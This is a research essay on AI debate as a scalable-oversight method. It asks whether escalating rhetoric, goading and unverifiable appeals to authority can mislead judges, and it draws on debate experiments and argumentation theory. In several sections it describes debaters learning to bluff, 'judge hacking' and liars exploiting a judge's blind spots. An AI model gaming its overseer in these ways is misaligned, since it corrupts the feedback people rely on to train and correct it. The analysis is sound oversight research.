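# Can AI debate keep its judges accurate when the debaters escalate their rhetoric?

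## How oversight by debate works and what escalation could do to it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side is right. Developers can use the verdict to evaluate the systems or to train them. The method depends on the judge following the evidence. In arguments between people, confidence and insults sometimes win without any evidence. If AI debaters can win that way too, the judge's verdicts will no longer reliably show which side is right.

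### The problem and the 2018 proposal

Today's chatbots learn much of their behaviour from feedback. Human raters (or AI models standing in for them) score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works only as far as the rater can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how tasks differ in what they require of the rater. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others nobody can demonstrate, but anyone can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In other cases, the answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, so the feedback rewards whatever looks right. *Scalable oversight* is the search for accurate feedback on tasks that are too hard for the rater to judge.

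Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's answer. Since the second system may also be mistaken or lying, the first can reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can settle. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

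"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge swings back. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard only a tiny part of what bears on the choice, and nothing about Alaskan summers or Hawaii. But if both debaters are strong, each has had every reason to pick the most damaging reply available, so the answer that survives has some claim to be the best one.

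All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treated that as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting. Theorists have since proved formal guarantees, but these rest on assumptions about the judge. The 2018 game also lets each agent choose its answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They considered a less adversarial version that rewards both agents when both are acting honestly, but thought it worse because the agents could collude on a consistent pair of lies.

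### One debate, turn by turn

Debate experiments mostly take one of two forms. In one, two debaters defend opposed answers to the same question. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater was assigned the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one, so one side always had to argue for something false, unlike in the 2018 game. In the opening round, both debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words without seeing the other's text. In the next two rounds, each could read the earlier arguments and attacked the other's. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text. The judge, who was told to trust only marked quotations, then read the transcript and picked an answer.

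In the other form, a proposer gives the only answer and a critic responds to it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this form to train a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The proposer writes a full solution and the critic writes a short critique. In a longer variant, the proposer then gets a rebuttal. The judge, a smaller model, votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct, and the debaters split the reward in proportion to the votes. Six votes for the proposer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains only from votes to reject the answer, so it earns nothing by admitting that a solution is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer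 and both could win, which removes much of the motive for attacking a good answer.

To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge may ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with a consultant that argues for the right answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has much the same structure, because one model argues for its answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

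Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task they tried, but cautioned that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that the result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI picks its own answer, so it is no longer made to argue for the wrong one half the time. Both versions are useful for studying escalation because a consultant can bluster as much as a debater, so comparing either one with debate shows how much of the bluster's effect a live opponent undoes.

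### Checking an answer, training a model, and discussion without a judge

Debate can serve as a check on a single answer, with two models arguing and a judge deciding between them. The 2018 proposal was meant for training, where the verdicts become rewards and the debaters learn to win more often. After training, the model can answer without a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue from such training that a system is safe. The argument depends, among other things, on human judgments that reliably reward correct answers. A judge who falls for a bluff while checking one answer makes one mistake, but in training the same weakness repeatedly rewards bluffing, so the model learns to bluff. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate only as a check, which they offered as a proxy for its value in training.

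Researchers also use "debate" for multi-agent discussion, in which AI agents try to convince one another or agree on an answer without a separate judge. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents argue over controversial topics and found that a toxic agent persuaded its civil opponent more often than the reverse. Because these debates had no judge and no correct answer, the finding is about how hostility affects an opponent and doesn't tell us how it affects a judge's accuracy.

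### What counts as escalation

*Rhetorical escalation* is a rise from turn to turn in force, hostility or claimed certainty without a matching rise in evidence. A critic that grows more certain because it has just found a counterexample is not escalating. *Goading* is a move meant to provoke the opponent into a poor reply, such as an insult, a taunt or an accusation of bad faith. An *appeal to authority* supports a claim by pointing to who is said to hold it, and it is legitimate or not depending on whether anyone can check it. (Argumentation theorists would describe the slide into hostility as a change in the type of dialogue, from one meant to settle a question to a quarrel.)

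Suppose the question in a debate is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The proposer adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53. But that sum counts six numbers twice, so the right answer is 47.

| Move | What the debater writes | The evidence-based reply it could have given |
|---|---|---|
| Goading, by the critic | "You know this is wrong and you are hoping the judge can't count. Go on, defend it." | "15 is in both lists. So are 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Take those six away and the total is 47." |
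| Appeal to authority, by the critic | "Three professors of number theory have looked at this answer and rejected it." | "When two lists overlap, you subtract the overlap once: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47." |
| Rhetorical escalation, by the proposer over three turns | "The answer is 53." Later: "The answer is obviously 53." Later still: "53 is beyond dispute and the critic is wasting everyone's time." | "I did count 15 and five other numbers twice. The answer is 47." |

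The critic is right here, but it could have sent the same taunt and cited the same professors if the proposer had answered 47. The proposer could also have grown just as certain with either answer. The replies in the right column would not work if the answer were 47, because they depend on six particular numbers being in both lists. So a judge swayed by the middle column is relying on something that carries no information about who is right. Citing the professors would be a fair argument if the critic named them and the judge could look up their working. The marked quotations in the experiment by Khan and colleagues are a fair appeal to a source, since a program has confirmed that the words are in the story.

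### Three routes to harm, and how to measure each

Escalation could affect the opposing debater, the judge, or what training rewards. Heated rhetoric may disrupt the opponent's arguments without swaying the judge, or the reverse, so each effect needs its own measure.

An honest debater may falter or concede, and the judge then never hears the refutation on which the method depends. The natural measure is the *concession rate*, the share of debates in which a debater abandons its position, but it means little unless it is split by who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which a model had to argue for an assigned position. On a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, models assigned the false answer gave it up 54% of the time, which is the desired result. The count also missed most of the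 conversations in which a model never argued for its assigned position, catching only about 30% of them.

Studies of discussions without a judge also suggest that a debater that never backs down is a poor goal. Agents in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) switched answers in only about 5% of turns, mostly after conceding to a peer's pushback. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) followed 6,925 discussions among three copies of the same model and found 253 in which a correct majority became wrong. Keeping every group at its opening answer would have prevented 251 of those collapses, but it would also have prevented 804 cases in which a wrong majority corrected itself.

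Escalated rhetoric may sway the judge, and the basic measure, *judge accuracy* (the share of verdicts that are correct), could miss the effect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave a manipulative style sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit in a detective story and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Their human judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the style. In a balanced design like that, overall accuracy could stay the same even though judges are open to manipulation, because the style pushes them towards the correct verdict about as often as away from it.

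Accuracy also combines two errors, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues regard accepting wrong answers as worse for training, since it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. That seems right when wrongful rejections are rare, but an aggressive critic could make them common, so studies should separately report the share of correct answers rejected. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* accounts for both errors. It is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 when they are unrelated to it and −1 when they are always wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 76 of the correct ones and 19 of the 20 wrong ones is right 77% of the time, but the coefficient is 0 because the judge accepts 95% of both groups. A judge who accepts 61 of the correct ones and 4 of the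 wrong ones is also right 77% of the time, but has a coefficient of 0.47.

Training may reward escalation even if nobody intends it to. Suppose that capital letters and an accusation move two of the judge's eight votes from a correct proposer to the critic. The split goes from six–two to four–four, the critic's reward doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and training makes capitals and accusations more likely next time. A losing debater has a further incentive to escalate. Irving and colleagues noted that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because only winning counts and wild play raises the odds of an upset, and they expected the same in debates with a win-or-lose verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for a model's exploitation of its judge's biases. Detecting it requires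 repeated measurements during training. Kenton and colleagues look for a fall in the judge's Matthews coefficient, and a full account would also track how often the debaters escalate and concede. In Kenton and colleagues' own work, critics conceded frequently at the start of training and rarely by the end.

### Why a debater's win rate is not enough

Win rate is the easiest figure to collect because it only requires counting how often the judge picks a debater's side, with no answer key. Khan and colleagues use it to measure persuasiveness for that reason. But without an answer key, win rate alone cannot show whether debate keeps the judge accurate. Suppose a proposer is right on 75 of 100 problems. An ideal judge gives the critic 25 wins, all against wrong solutions. If the critic instead persuades the judge to reject 25 correct solutions, and the judge accepts all 25 wrong ones, the critic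 still gets 25 wins, but the judge is right only half the time.

Trends in win rates are also hard to interpret. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants did the same. A flat win rate during training could mean that both debaters have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same pace, whether at mathematics or at bluffing. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues tested each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. But this measures only skill at winning, so the judge's accuracy has to be measured separately, on problems with known answers.

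Accuracy can overstate how well an oversight protocol works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. The model they tested on grade-school maths chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight. They propose running the same protocol twice, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and comparing the agent's scores. If the judge gives the truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying agent's answer 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The agent scores higher when it tells the truth, but it still scores fairly well when it lies. Researchers studying escalation could measure this difference with and without insults. The incentive to be honest would shrink if insults helped the lying agent more, and stay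 the same if they raised both scores equally.

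## What argumentation theory says about debates that turn into quarrels

Argumentation theorists were asking why some disagreements end in agreement and others in a fight long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems. They treat arguing as something two parties do for a purpose, and they judge each move by whether it serves that purpose. This lets them explain what is wrong with goading. A bare taunt contains no inference, so a logician has little basis for faulting it, but it can still be out of place if it doesn't serve the purpose of the conversation.

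### Six types of dialogue

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted conversations by their starting situation, what each party wants and what the parties are trying to achieve together. The table follows Walton and Macagno's restatement in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (2007). The last column gives an example of each type.

| Type | Starting situation | What each party wants | Common goal | Example |
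|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | To persuade the other | To resolve the conflict by argument | Two doctors disagree about a diagnosis |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To find a proof or destroy one | Knowledge that all accept | Investigators reconstruct a plane crash |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need each other | The best deal for itself | A deal | A union and an employer discuss pay |
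| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | To gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | To spread knowledge | A tourist asks the way to the station |
| Deliberation | Somebody has to act | To influence the outcome | A decision | A council considers a new reactor |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | To strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional accommodation in the relationship | A separating couple trade blame |

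Walton and Krabbe meant these types as ideals for assessing real conversations, which often mix several of them. Even the eristic type has a shared goal, since a quarrel can release feelings that might otherwise lead to violence.

The quarrel is one kind of eristic dialogue. In *About Old and New Dialectic*, Krabbe and van Laar (2007) describe another, the eristic discussion, in which the parties compete to see who is cleverer at building arguments that devastate the other side, or appear to. An eristic discussion can be polite. A filter for rude words would therefore miss an AI critic that calmly invents a new spurious critique every turn, though that critic is no more engaged in persuasion dialogue than one that hurls insults.

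### Keeping a record of commitments

To decide when somebody has lost an argument, theorists need a record of what each side has conceded. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed giving each party a *commitment store*, a running list of the statements it has accepted. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) explains that a party adds a statement to its store by asserting it. If it answers yes to a question, it also accepts whatever the question presupposes. It can try to withdraw a statement by declaring "no commitment", though theorists disagree about when to allow this. Each side tries to prove its own thesis using only premises from the other's store.

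The commitment store records what a party has said, whether or not the party believes it. Frans van Eemeren, a Dutch argumentation theorist, defends this approach under the name "externalization" in his chapter of *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century*, edited by Ribeiro (2009). On his account, a party that accepts a statement publicly commits to no longer attacking it. This approach suits AI debaters because their beliefs are hard to establish, while anyone with the transcript can record their commitments. However, the store won't expose a debater that lies consistently from start to finish.

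Hamblin's original rules had a loophole that let a party avoid taking any position by answering "no commitment" to every question. Walton closed it by dividing each party's store of commitments into a light side, for those the party has stated, and a dark side, for those it holds but has not stated. If a party denies a commitment on its dark side, the rules move that commitment to the light side, where the opponent can use it as a premise.

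In the earlier counting example, the proposer added 33 and 20 to get 53. The light side of its store contains those three figures. The dark side contains the assumption that no number is in both lists, because the sum is wrong without it. When the critic asks about that assumption, the proposer makes it explicit by either admitting or denying it. The critic then asks whether 15 is divisible by both 3 and 5. Once the proposer says yes, its store contains a contradiction. It can remove the contradiction only by giving up the assumption, and then it has no support for 53.

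Suppose the critic had written that the proposer was hoping the judge couldn't count. That sentence would add no statement about the numbers to either store and remove none. The proposer's third and most emphatic assertion of 53 also adds nothing, since 53 was in the proposer's store from the start. In these terms, rhetorical escalation is language getting stronger while the stores stay the same. A program could look for that pattern if it could tell a new premise from a reworded old one.

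### Fallacies as concealed shifts

A *dialectical shift* is a change from one type of dialogue to another, and many shifts are useful. Walton and Macagno give the example of a homeowner and a builder negotiating the depth of a house's foundations. The builder offers two feet as a trade for an earlier concession. The owner declines to trade and asks what the building code requires. This turns the negotiation into a search for information, and the answer will help them reach a sensible deal.

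In *The New Dialectic* (1998), Walton set conditions for a legitimate shift from one dialogue to another. As Krabbe and van Laar read them, the new dialogue must serve the goals of the old one, the speaker must make the change clear, and the other party must agree to it, at least tacitly. The conditions don't apply to a harmless interruption after which the parties resume where they left off.

Walton thought that many traditional fallacies were shifts between types of dialogue that broke these conditions. An argument that would be acceptable in one type of dialogue is used in another, where it only looks acceptable. For example, a union leader who warns of a strike during pay talks is making an ordinary negotiating move. If the question is whether the company can afford the raise, the same warning is not evidence that it can. Such fallacies fool people because listeners recognise a form of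 argument that they have often been right to accept.

Walton illustrates the shift to a quarrel with a Canadian parliamentary debate of December 1989 over a planned sales tax. John Turner, the leader of the opposition, listed election promises that he said the government had broken. He then asked why the finance minister did not apply the tax to his own party's election lies, which would make the deficit "disappear overnight". The minister replied that he had heard a lot of needless abuse and that if they were going to have a debate, they should have one. Walton agrees with the minister and says Turner contributed nothing to the debate. That seems too harsh, since anyone could check Turner's list and it bore on whether to trust the government's claims about the tax. The joke about taxing lies turned the debate into a quarrel.

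### Is an oversight debate an inquiry or a fight?

Walton and Krabbe classed ordinary debate as a mixture of persuasion and eristic (quarrelsome) dialogue, held before a third party. Walton added that each debater's real goal is to win over an audience or referee, with arguments that can be persuasive "without necessarily being very rational". He thought a good debate should come close to a *critical discussion*, a persuasion dialogue in which the parties resolve their disagreement on its merits, but that many don't.

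To the overseer, an oversight debate looks like an inquiry, because it starts from an open question, such as whether a solution is correct, and the overseer wants the answer. If two debaters defend opposed answers, their exchange has the form of persuasion dialogue. Aristotle described a practice that is an even closer match, in which a layperson tests a supposed expert by questioning. As Krabbe and van Laar reconstruct it, the questioner uses premises that ordinary people would accept and tries to show that the expert doesn't really know the subject. Aristotle also saw that a skilled questioner could use tricks to "refute" a real expert, as a critic does when it talks a judge out of a correct answer.

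The contest looks eristic from the debaters' side, because the zero-sum reward that Kenton and colleagues used almost exactly matches the eristic aim of winning in the eyes of onlookers. A party to a persuasion dialogue is supposed to concede when it has lost the argument, but a zero-sum reward discourages conceding.

The usual reply is that a court works in much the same way as AI debate. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer need not be seeking the truth, but each has a reason to expose what the other would like to hide, and the judge or jury hears both. Krabbe and van Laar argue more generally that competition between the parties can be a means to their common goal. Each side in a persuasion dialogue also wants to win, so wanting to win can't be enough to make a dialogue eristic.

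The comparison with a court depends on the court's rules, though. Walton, in *Informal Logic*, holds that participants in a dialogue are obliged to cooperate as well as pursue their own goals. Lawyers have such duties, including not knowingly presenting false evidence. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and a judge can cut off abusive questioning. A model in training has no comparable duties unless its developers build them into the reward or the format. Khan and colleagues' experiment included one such safeguard, a program that marked genuine quotations. Elasky and colleagues changed the incentive by letting both debaters win. Without such measures, the comparison relies entirely on the judge, and if the judge rewards abuse, nothing in the contest favours the truth.

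So the debaters' aims are eristic but the purpose of the debate is not, and a move can be acceptable by one and unacceptable by the other. Walton wanted to judge every move by the type of dialogue in which the parties began, while Krabbe and van Laar think the evaluator should choose the standard. For oversight debate, both approaches favour the standard of the overseer, who set up the debate and wants a correct answer. By that standard, an insult may be a bad move even if it is an excellent way for a debater to earn reward.

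### Goading

In argumentation theory, insults and accusations of bad faith are forms of *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person who holds a view. Walton regards such attacks as especially dangerous because they often turn a discussion into a quarrel. The target is tempted to respond with similar attacks.

Around 1831, the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer compiled 38 dishonest tricks for winning arguments, some of which deliberately provoke a quarrel. They are available in English in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer; the Art of Controversy* (2004). The eighth, *Make Your Opponent Angry*, recommends insolence and repeated unfairness, because an angry person is "incapable of judging aright" and can't see where the advantage lies. The twenty-seventh, *Anger Indicates a Weak Point*, advises pressing harder on any argument that unexpectedly makes the opponent angry, since it has probably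 touched a weakness. The last advises a debater who sees that the opponent is winning to become personal and rude.

Schopenhauer's eighth trick is to make the opponent angry, so that he argues worse and may leave a good case undefended. The twenty-seventh, which treats anger as a sign of a weak case, suggests how the same trick could also mislead a judge. If the judge reads anger that way, a debater can produce the sign by insulting the opponent enough. Schopenhauer was writing about people, and it takes experiments to find out whether an AI debater argues worse after an insult.

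An attack can also work without making anyone angry. Van Eemeren's *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* (2007) gives an example from the Canadian parliament in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had said a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member known for his drinking, objected that he had bought the plane and knew it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau replied that it wouldn't need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The joke made it practically impossible for Hees to keep up his objection, and Trudeau never had to answer it.

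But some remarks about an opponent are fair. In a conversation that Walton and Macagno discuss, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. This is a reason not to take her word for it, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. In an oversight debate, a proposer could point out that the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects an answer. The judge would then have good reason to discount the critic's unsupported claims, but not to ignore the six numbers that the proposer counted twice, because the judge can check those whatever the critic's motives are.

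Theorists disagree over accusations of inconsistency. Van Eemeren classes pointing out a contradiction in the other party's words or deeds as a form of ad hominem, because it can silence them. Walton thinks it is often reasonable, and gives the example of a man who lectures his wife on putting family before work and then stays in a business meeting while their daughter is ill at day care. Walton's view suits oversight debate better, because a debater who catches its opponent in a contradiction gives the judge evidence that the judge can verify without knowing the subject. But a contradiction between what the opponent says now and what it said in an earlier, unrelated debate probably has little bearing on the answer.

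It is less clear what the target of goading should do. Aristotle thought it was sometimes necessary to attack the speaker when an obstructive opponent made proper discussion impossible, and Krabbe and van Laar think modern theorists still need rules for dealing with unreasonable opponents. The Canadian finance minister's answer is a better model than retaliation. An AI debater could say in one sentence that the insult doesn't bear on the question and then go back to the evidence. With a limit of 150 words per turn, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a longer reply to the insult would leave less room for evidence that helps the judge.

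### Appeals to authority

Nobody can check everything, so a rule against relying on experts would be useless. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the reasonable form of an appeal to expert opinion. If an expert in a subject says that a claim within that subject is true, it is plausible to take it as true. The conclusion is *defeasible*, meaning that it stands until somebody finds a good enough reason to drop it.

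Walton gives six critical questions for finding such reasons. Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether a program can safely open files uploaded by strangers. The program uses pickle, a Python module that saves data to a file and restores it later. The critic says the program is unsafe and cites the warning in the official Python documentation against loading pickle data from untrusted sources. The proposer replies that leading security experts have reviewed the program and consider it safe.

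| Critical question | The critic cites the Python documentation | The proposer cites "leading security experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Python's developers maintain the module | The proposer names nobody, so the judge can't tell |
| Field: is the source an expert in the relevant field? | Yes, the warning concerns their own module | Security is a broad field, and the experts may know little about Python |
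| Opinion: what did the source actually assert? | The judge can read the exact warning | The judge has only the proposer's paraphrase |
| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | The developers have no stake in the debate | The experts might work for the program's owner |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | The judge can compare other security guidance | "Leading" implies agreement without showing any |
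| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | Anyone can make a harmless file that runs a command when pickle loads it | The proposer describes no test |

The critic's appeal passes all six questions, but the documentation shows only that loading strangers' files with pickle is dangerous. The critic still has to establish from the code that this program lets strangers' files reach pickle. The proposer's appeal fails the first question, and Walton describes this kind of failure as one of the most common problems with everyday appeals to experts. Language models can also invent sources, so even a named expert needs checking.

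Walton reports a more skeptical argument than his own, by Moti Mizrahi, that expert opinion gives weak support at best because studies find that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton answers that people still have to rely on experts and should question them instead of accepting or dismissing them outright. Mizrahi's evidence probably matters less when the judge can check the claim directly in the cited source, as with the documentation.

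Questioning experts is hard. Walton notes that people tend to defer to an authority, and that a clever arguer can make anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. A judge who knows less than the debaters is in an especially weak position. But a critic could also keep questioning a good source until the debate runs out of turns. Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, addresses this by dividing the burden of proof. The side that cited the expert must answer some questions or lose the point, while other questions count against the expert only if the questioner backs them with evidence. In an oversight debate, it would make sense to require the side citing an expert to say who the expert is and where the judge can find the statement, and to require a side alleging bias to support the allegation.

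Developers could also settle which authorities debaters may appeal to before the debate starts. Van Eemeren argues that in informal conversation an appeal to authority is sound if the parties have agreed to allow it and specified what kind of authority counts. He points out that standards differ between settings, since a precedent can decide a legal case but not a scientific question. A list of approved sources would work similarly for AI debaters, but it wouldn't help on questions those sources don't cover.

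### Escalation and the rules of critical discussion

Van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed *pragma-dialectics*, a theory with ten rules for critical discussion. They define a fallacy as any move that breaks one of these rules and so makes it harder to resolve the disagreement on its merits.

The parties can want to win and still argue reasonably. Van Eemeren and his colleague Peter Houtlosser call the attempt to do both *strategic manoeuvring*. Arguers choose which points to raise, adapt them to the audience and look for the most effective wording. This is legitimate until the wish to persuade overrides the commitment to a fair exchange. The manoeuvring has then "derailed", and the result is a fallacy. Derailed moves are hard to spot because they look much like sound ones, and listeners normally assume that a speaker is being reasonable.

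By this standard, forceful language is acceptable if the evidence supports it. But the proposer that ends up calling 53 "beyond dispute" has derailed, because presenting a position as self-evident avoids the burden of proof. If it also declares the matter closed, it is trying to stop the critic from raising doubts. If it keeps defending 53 after its defence has failed, it is refusing to withdraw a position it should give up.

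Some of the ten rules are much easier to enforce than others. The table paraphrases the rules from van Eemeren and lists what a judge or a program would need to enforce each one.

| Rule | What it requires | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Neither side stops the other from stating or doubting a position | The transcript for insults, threats and claims that the matter is closed; sometimes intent, to tell silencing from a fair challenge |
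| Burden of proof | A side defends its position when asked | The transcript, which shows unanswered challenges |
| Standpoint | A side attacks what the other actually claimed | The transcript, for comparison with earlier turns |
| Relevance | A side's support bears on its position | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Unexpressed premise | Neither side invents hidden assumptions for the other or disowns its own | Some knowledge of the subject, to work out what an argument assumes |
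| Starting point | Neither side denies an agreed premise or treats a disputed one as agreed | The transcript, if the debate opens with a list of agreed premises |
| Argument scheme | A side uses a suitable kind of argument correctly | Outside facts, such as whether a cited expert exists |
| Validity | The conclusion follows once all premises are explicit | Skill in logic, or a proof checker for formal proofs |
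| Closure | A side withdraws a position it has failed to defend, or doubts that the other has answered | Knowledge of whether the defence succeeded |
| Usage | Both sides write clearly and read each other carefully | The transcript for ambiguity; intent, to tell whether it was deliberate |

Not knowing the subject is a bigger problem for whoever enforces the rules of a debate than not knowing a debater's intent. A judge can correct a misquotation without knowing whether it was deliberate, and penalising misquotation in training should make it less common either way. An enforcer with only the transcript can catch insults, unanswered challenges and misquotations, but it can't catch a relevant-sounding objection that is false, or tell whether a defence has failed. The judge in an oversight debate has to decide those questions, and usually knows less about the subject than the debaters do. If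 developers penalised only the visible violations, a debater could learn to stay polite and win with false objections.

Debaters can also misuse the rules against each other. One of Schopenhauer's tricks is to falsely accuse the opponent of begging the question, and an AI debater could make groundless complaints about straw men or unanswered challenges. Having a separate program flag violations would be safer than rewarding debaters for reporting them.

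The closure rule also raises a problem for the judge. Van Eemeren considers it a fallacy to conclude that a position is true because somebody has defended it successfully, or because nobody has successfully defended the opposite. A successful defence only obliges the other side to drop its doubts. But an oversight debate uses the verdict as evidence about what is true. This is reasonable if the judge knows that exactly one of two answers is right, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and if weak arguing is a sign of a weak case. When both answers could be wrong, a debater with a false answer can win because its opponent argued badly.

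Van Eemeren cites Daniel O'Keefe's reviews of persuasion experiments, which seem to suggest that sound arguments generally persuade people better than fallacious ones. This is some reason for optimism about audiences, but the finding is about averages, and training rewards debaters for whatever persuades one particular judge.

### Can language models follow the structure of a debate?

An AI judge might enforce these rules across many debates, if it could recognise premises, relevance and answered objections. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested whether language models that argue well can also recognise these things. They collected 51 debates on topics ranging from whether cats are better than dogs to whether young children should have smartphones. People argued with ChatGPT in 10 debates and with a version of GPT-4 that followed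 a formal dialogue model in 28. In the other 13, both debaters were AI models.

The dialogue model descended from the commitment systems described above. Debaters could assert a statement, ask whether it was true, demand a reason, withdraw a commitment or demand that the opponent resolve a conflict, among other moves. In early tests, the AI debater sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made, so de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and added rules for conceding. Participants rated this debater's persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for plain ChatGPT, and 11% said it had changed their minds. Some praised its follow-up questions for making them examine their own views without drawing them into a confrontation. This suggests that a debater can follow rules of dialogue and still be persuasive, though the study had no correct answers to check a judge against.

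Five professional annotators then analysed the transcripts. They identified the arguments and recorded whether each was backed by reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. They also scored each argument's strength and named a winner. Four other language models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, did the same task. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The annotators averaged 0.86 among themselves on the questions about arguments. Agreement between the models and the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, and the best model averaged about 0.3. The models tended to repeat the same label, and often labelled a passage as not an argument when the annotators had treated it as one.

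The models also seemed inconsistent. The annotators picked the side with the higher total argument score as the winner 73% of the time, while the models' picks matched their own scores 55% of the time on average. De Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models could persuade without understanding the dialogue.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. All four models were out by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 also often failed to follow the requested answer format. The consistency measure is flawed because it relies on total scores, and a side with one decisive argument can deserve to win yet score lower than a side with several decent ones. The annotators agreed only moderately on who had won, with a kappa of 0.41. The study does show that a model can debate well without refereeing well. A developer who wants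 a model to enforce rules of argument should therefore test it directly on that task, using transcripts in which experts have marked the violations.

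## What the formal models of debate assume about the judge

Mathematical models of debate assume that the judge correctly answers the one small question left at the end. Under this assumption, a weak judge can learn a great deal from two strong debaters. Escalation matters because it could make the judge get that question wrong.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting

Lying may be harder than refuting a lie because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one fault in it. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if so, debate would have honest *Nash equilibria*, pairs of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. In an honest equilibrium, both debaters would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could.

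"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program always argued for a wrong digit. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels from a debate, it was correct 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if that program could change its answer during the debate.

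Debaters in this game can't fake a pixel or choose the tone in which they reveal one, so the result supports the claim only for debates without rhetoric. The judge's remaining errors are more worrying, because the program playing the liar had found and exploited the judge's weaknesses. With random pixels the errors were fairly scattered, but in debate the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

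### How a dispute narrows to one claim

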